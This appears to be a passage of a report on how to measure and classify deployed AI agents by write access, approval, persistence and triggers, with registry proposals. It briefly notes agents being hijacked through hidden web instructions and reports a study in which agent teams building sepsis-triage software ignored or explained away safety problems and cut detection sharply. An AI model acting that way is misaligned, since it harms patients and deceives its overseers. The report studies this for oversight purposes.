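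Counting read-only agents separately from agents that can write is the best first step, but read-only agents aren't harmless. *How are AI agents used?* reports that mistakes by agents in real use have deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. A company may be able to restore a deleted database from a backup, but it can't undo the exposure of records. Reading also makes writing riskier, because an agent that browses the open web is more exposed to hijacking through hidden instructions. A count should therefore show how many agents can both read and write.

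Narrow tools are easier to assess than general ones. A tool that only issues refunds has an obvious worst case, which a company can reduce by capping the refund amount. A browser has no such limit, because what an agent can do with it depends on where the agent is logged in. For general tools, a company should therefore list the accounts the agent can reach as well as the tools.

The list should also include other agents. The US government taxonomy used in *How are AI agents used?* treats interaction with other agents as a type of action. A read-only agent that can ask a payment agent to pay a bill has some power over payments even though it has no payment tool.

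Whether an action is reversible depends on the system the agent changes. A programmer can undo a code edit in seconds if the company keeps earlier versions, but otherwise the edit may be permanent. The system's owner can therefore judge reversibility better than a model provider such as Anthropic, which based its figure of 0.8% for irreversible calls on what Claude could infer from each request. Even the owner can overestimate how much can be undone. Northmoor could correct 2,000 wrong addresses in its database, but it could not recall the letters it had already sent to them.

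Tool calls show what an agent has done, which can be less than its permissions allow. An agent that can delete a database but never has will look safe in a log, and an agent with many permissions may use only one of them. A company should report both, using permissions to determine an agent's class and calls to show how active it is.

### How long an agent keeps going

Goal persistence, meaning how long a system pursues an objective without a fresh human instruction, is harder to measure. There are three obvious candidates:

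| Measure | Who can observe it | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Run time without human input | The company running the agent, and sometimes the model provider | A faster model finishes the same job sooner |
| Memory across sessions | The company running the agent | Stored preferences are not goals |
| Starts by schedule or event | The company running the agent, and the platform if it handles the trigger | A simple script can start itself too |

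Anthropic measured run time by the length of Claude Code's turns. This measure works poorly for an agent that does many short jobs. The shop's invoice workflow might run for only ten seconds per invoice but keep paying suppliers for years.

Memory matters more for open-ended work. *How are AI agents used?* contrasts customer service agents on older models, which typically handle simple requests without remembering earlier ones, with research agents that use layers of memory to make steady progress over long projects. The paper treats memory as part of goal complexity, but memory also helps an agent keep a goal. Assessors can test for this by checking whether the agent can resume an unfinished task in a new session without anyone restating it, which an assistant that remembers only a user's preferred spelling could not do.

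Whether an agent starts on a schedule or in response to an event is the easiest of the three properties to record. Someone has to set up the trigger, so a company can answer yes or no from the agent's configuration. This measure includes the invoice workflow, which run time and memory both exclude. It doesn't measure how much the agent can decide, so a company should report it alongside autonomy and tool access.

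In *Adoption Telemetry*, Young (2026) proposes a way to measure from a company's logs how far employees have changed the way they work with AI. The method places users in five stages, from not having tried a tool to depending on it. To reach the third stage, a user must be active in at least three different weeks. The fourth requires at least six active weeks, mostly long sessions and a success rate of at least 55%. Young tested the method on simulated groups of 167 employees over 149 days, and the software correctly identified one healthy pattern of use and five types of failure. But Young developed the thresholds and the simulated failures together, and says that the thresholds still need testing against real outcomes.

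The method assumes that a person starts each interaction. This is true of assistants, and of agents that carry out several steps after a person starts them and then have their work reviewed, but not of what Young calls autonomously operating agents, which run on schedules or triggers once someone has configured them.

Suppose an employee at the online shop asks an agent to check 400 invoices a month, one request at a time. She then sets it to start by itself whenever an invoice arrives:

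- Requests from the employee: from 400 to 0
- Invoices that the agent checks: still 400

The logs of human requests would look the same if she had given up on the agent. A count of active users would stop including the agent just as it began to work without her. Young acknowledges that someone using the method would interpret this as declining use and recommend getting people to use the agent again.

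Young also proposes recording what happened to each piece of an agent's work. The agent may have completed it without review, handed it to a person by design, or abandoned it, or a person may have accepted or overridden it. These outcomes exist even when no person started the job, so they could cover scheduled agents. But Young hasn't built this part. Recognising an override means linking an agent's output to something a person did later, and many companies don't record that link.

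Very little published data measures persistence. Microsoft's totals don't separate agents that run by themselves from those that answer questions. Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code left out non-interactive sessions. Pan and colleagues asked builders how many steps an agent could take, not how long it kept a goal. Lai and colleagues' count of Moltbook accounts that stayed active may be the closest to a count of persistent agents, though it may include scripts. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) note in *The Agentic Economy* that there is not yet globally comparable data on which tasks companies delegate to AI or how often people override it.

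### Why counts by class are better than one total

A company can combine these properties into a few classes. This is how Northmoor's active systems would look, leaving out the scripted chatbot and counting the coding agent once per user:

| Class | Agents | Write calls |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only, started by a person | 100 | 0 |
| Writes, with a person approving each action | 190 | 141,000 |
| Writes without approval of each action, started by a person | 60 | 60,000 |
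| Writes without approval of each action, started by an event | 5 | 10,000 |
| Total | 355 | 211,000 |

Five more unattended workflows at Northmoor would double the last class but barely change the total of 355. A risk manager could see from the table that those systems deserve attention first. A fuller version would split the writing classes into reversible and irreversible actions.

For the economy as a whole, Gondauri and Batiashvili argue that a single index could hide differences between its parts, so they report AI adoption, investment, robots and electricity use separately.

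An invented company shows what a total can hide. In one year, its agents make 200,000 edits that people review and 10,000 payments that nobody reviews. One action in every 1,000 results in an error that gets through, at a cost of $1 for an edit and $100 for a payment:

- Edits: 200,000 ÷ 1,000 × $1 = $200
- Payments: 10,000 ÷ 1,000 × $100 = $1,000

Payments make up about 5% of the actions and 83% of the cost. The total number of actions can even move in the opposite direction from the cost. Here are two possible second years with the same error rates:

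| Year | Edits | Payments | All actions | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200,000 | 10,000 | 210,000 | $1,200 |
| Second, with more edits | 400,000 | 5,000 | 405,000 | $900 |
| Second, with more payments | 150,000 | 30,000 | 180,000 | $3,150 |

In the first version of the second year, the number of actions rises by 93% and the cost falls by 25%. In the other, the number of actions falls by 14% and the cost more than doubles.

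This result depends on how much more a wrong payment costs than a wrong edit. If a wrong payment cost only $1, payments would account for 5% of both the actions and the cost of errors, and a single total would be enough. At $20, wrong payments would cost about as much overall as wrong edits. A single total would also be enough if the mix of edits and payments never changed, but companies are still changing what they let agents do.

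A company has to check its agents' work to find the error rates and costs, because counting by class doesn't supply them. But it needs the classes first, because it can't apply those figures to a total that mixes payments with edits.

### Objections to counting by class

Assigning a level of autonomy takes judgement, and careful people disagree about it, as the code-inspection test showed. Classes should therefore depend on facts that someone can look up, such as whether the agent can send money and whether an event can start it. The AI Agent Index's minimum of three tool calls is closer to this kind of criterion than its minimum autonomy level of L2. Some judgement will remain, especially about which actions are reversible. A publisher can deal with this by having two people classify the same sample and reporting how often they agree.

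Any threshold also gives companies a reason to relabel their agents. If unattended payments attract extra scrutiny, a company might add an "approve" button that an employee clicks 500 times a day without reading. This would move its agents into a safer class while hardly changing the risk. Young warns that people who know a measure has become a target can change their behavior to score well on it, and that high completion with falling review can look like success when it is rubber-stamping.

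Relabelling is easier to notice if the table includes every agent, whatever its class. If 50 agents moved from "unattended" to "approved" in the month a rule took effect, an auditor would know to examine those 50. The auditor could check how often people reject the agents' proposals, or insert some wrong invoices and see whether anyone catches them. A low rejection rate alone is weak evidence that people are approving proposals without checking them, because the agents may rarely make mistakes.

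Usage data can also expose what individual employees do. Young addresses this by reporting only on groups with at least 50 users and 60 days of data, and never scoring individuals. Under this rule, Northmoor could publish a figure for its 60 developers on automatic approval, but not for each of their departments. The rule also hides small teams, where an unusual and risky agent might be running. It matters less for the most worrying class, which includes Northmoor's five workflows. These start by themselves, so counting them reveals almost nothing about any employee.

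The most serious objection is that a few dangerous agents may matter more than all the others. Suppose the company with the edits and payments also has one agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of making a $10 million mistake:

- Expected cost per year: $10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = $10,000

That is more than eight times the cost of all the company's other errors, and in most years nothing would happen to reveal it. No count can replace an investigation of such an agent, but a table that narrows 355 agents to five makes the agent much easier to find. Companies should list the agents in their highest-risk class individually, with an owner and a worst case for each, and use counts for the rest.

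### Teams of agents and the capacity to run them

Counts by class treat each agent separately, but agents can behave differently in a team than alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In each team, one manager divided the work among eight coders.

In one task, they had to build software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. With 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients, nobody could meet both goals:

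- Lowest average cost of catching 27 cases: (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose how to balance safety against cost. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower, on average, than the single agents' software. The gap was about 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. More capable models had larger gaps on this task, though there was no clear trend across tasks.

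Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole system was safe, and more likely to ignore or explain away problems outside their own part. Adding a group chat or having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable fix was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system.

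A count by class would record nine coding agents the same way whether they worked alone or as a team, because their tools and settings could be identical. The count should therefore also record which agents work together and who is responsible for the result. The number of teams would be a poor measure of risk on its own, since the gap between agents working alone and in teams varied so much between models. The tasks were also designed to force a conflict between safety and business goals, and all the models came from one developer.

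Agents that never communicate can fail together too. *How are AI agents used?* points out that many agents run on the same few models, so a fault in one model can affect every agent built on it. If Northmoor's five workflows share a model, they are not five separate risks, because one bad update could disrupt all of them on the same day. A table of agents by model would show how many agents a fault in each model could affect.

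Counts of existing agents are also a poor guide to how many could be running soon. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) estimate this number from hardware in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They use projected 2025–2027 shipments of a scarce type of memory to work out how many AI chips companies could make, then multiply by the number of agents each chip could run at once. They count each continuously running session as one agent.

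They found that the hardware could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run. The choice of model alone therefore changes the total by a factor of ten or more. Working nonstop, the agents on the most capable models would supply as many hours as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a 40-hour working week, that implies:

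- Agents per full-time employee: 40 ÷ 168 ≈ 0.24
- Lower estimate: 140 million × 0.24 ≈ 33 million agents
- Upper estimate: 700 million × 0.24 ≈ 170 million agents

These are estimates of capacity, and actual use could be lower. Companies also need chips for training models and answering ordinary chatbot questions, and Li and Bye say demand may not grow fast enough to use all of that capacity. Delays in building data centres could also keep some chips idle.

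The capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than the number of chips suggests. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that this capacity grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, explain that performance in running models can improve much more than raw computing speed. This matters for risk assessment, since a company's count of unattended agents may not stay small for long if it is small because they are expensive to run.

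### Identifiers and registries

Separate companies hold most of the information needed for counts by class. Combining it would require recognising the same agent in different records. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes agent identifiers, which would show whether an interaction involves an AI agent and, in some versions, which one. An identifier could also link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. The paper suggests that governments could use statistics based on identifiers to learn how much agents operate in high-risk settings.

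*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) extends the idea to agents that create other agents. A harmful task might be hard to spot if an agent splits it among sub-agents, but identifiers could link their work to the original agent. Existing login tokens can't do this, because each one works only with a particular service and doesn't connect an agent with its sub-agents.

Such links would also help with the question of whether to count an agent and its copies as one. Suppose the shop's refund agent creates 20 sub-agents. With linked identifiers, a statistician could report one original agent or 21 agents in total, and a reader could convert one figure into the other. Without the links, the shop's bank might mistake the 21 agents for unrelated customers.

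A registry would store the identifiers together with information about each agent. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025) proposes a directory in which a registration authority checks new agents, a certificate authority issues digital certificates that others can use to verify an agent's identity, and the registry records each agent's capabilities and security policies. This would make mass registration harder than it was on Moltbook, but a certificate doesn't show how closely anyone supervises the agent. For a count by class, each entry would also need to state the agent's write access, approval settings and triggers, and someone would have to check them.

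Entries also need to expire. *AgentHub* (2025) takes its model from software registries, where publishers can release a package, mark it as outdated or withdraw it. If agents' owners did the same, a registry would list fewer agents that are no longer in use. Many owners would probably forget, so a registry used for counting should also record when each agent last ran.

No single registry is likely to cover everything. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) compares five approaches that suit different needs. The MCP registry is best for tools, while Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is meant for companies that need to govern their own agents. Google's A2A uses a simpler method in which an agent's owner publishes a small file at a standard web address. Researchers could count those files, but they would find only agents whose owners wanted them found. If the shop's refund agent appeared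 in three registries under different names, adding up the totals would count it three times.

Designing identifiers for agents may be easier than getting companies to use them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that a service meant only for agents could refuse those that lack an identifier. This would be harder for a website that also serves ordinary software, because an agent without an identifier could look like any other program. Payment services may be a good place to start, since they already have to identify their customers and they handle some of the actions that matter most.

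Identifiers could also help attackers find particular agents and their users. A registry could reduce this risk by publishing only the total for each class of agent, but outsiders would then need an independent auditor to check the totals.
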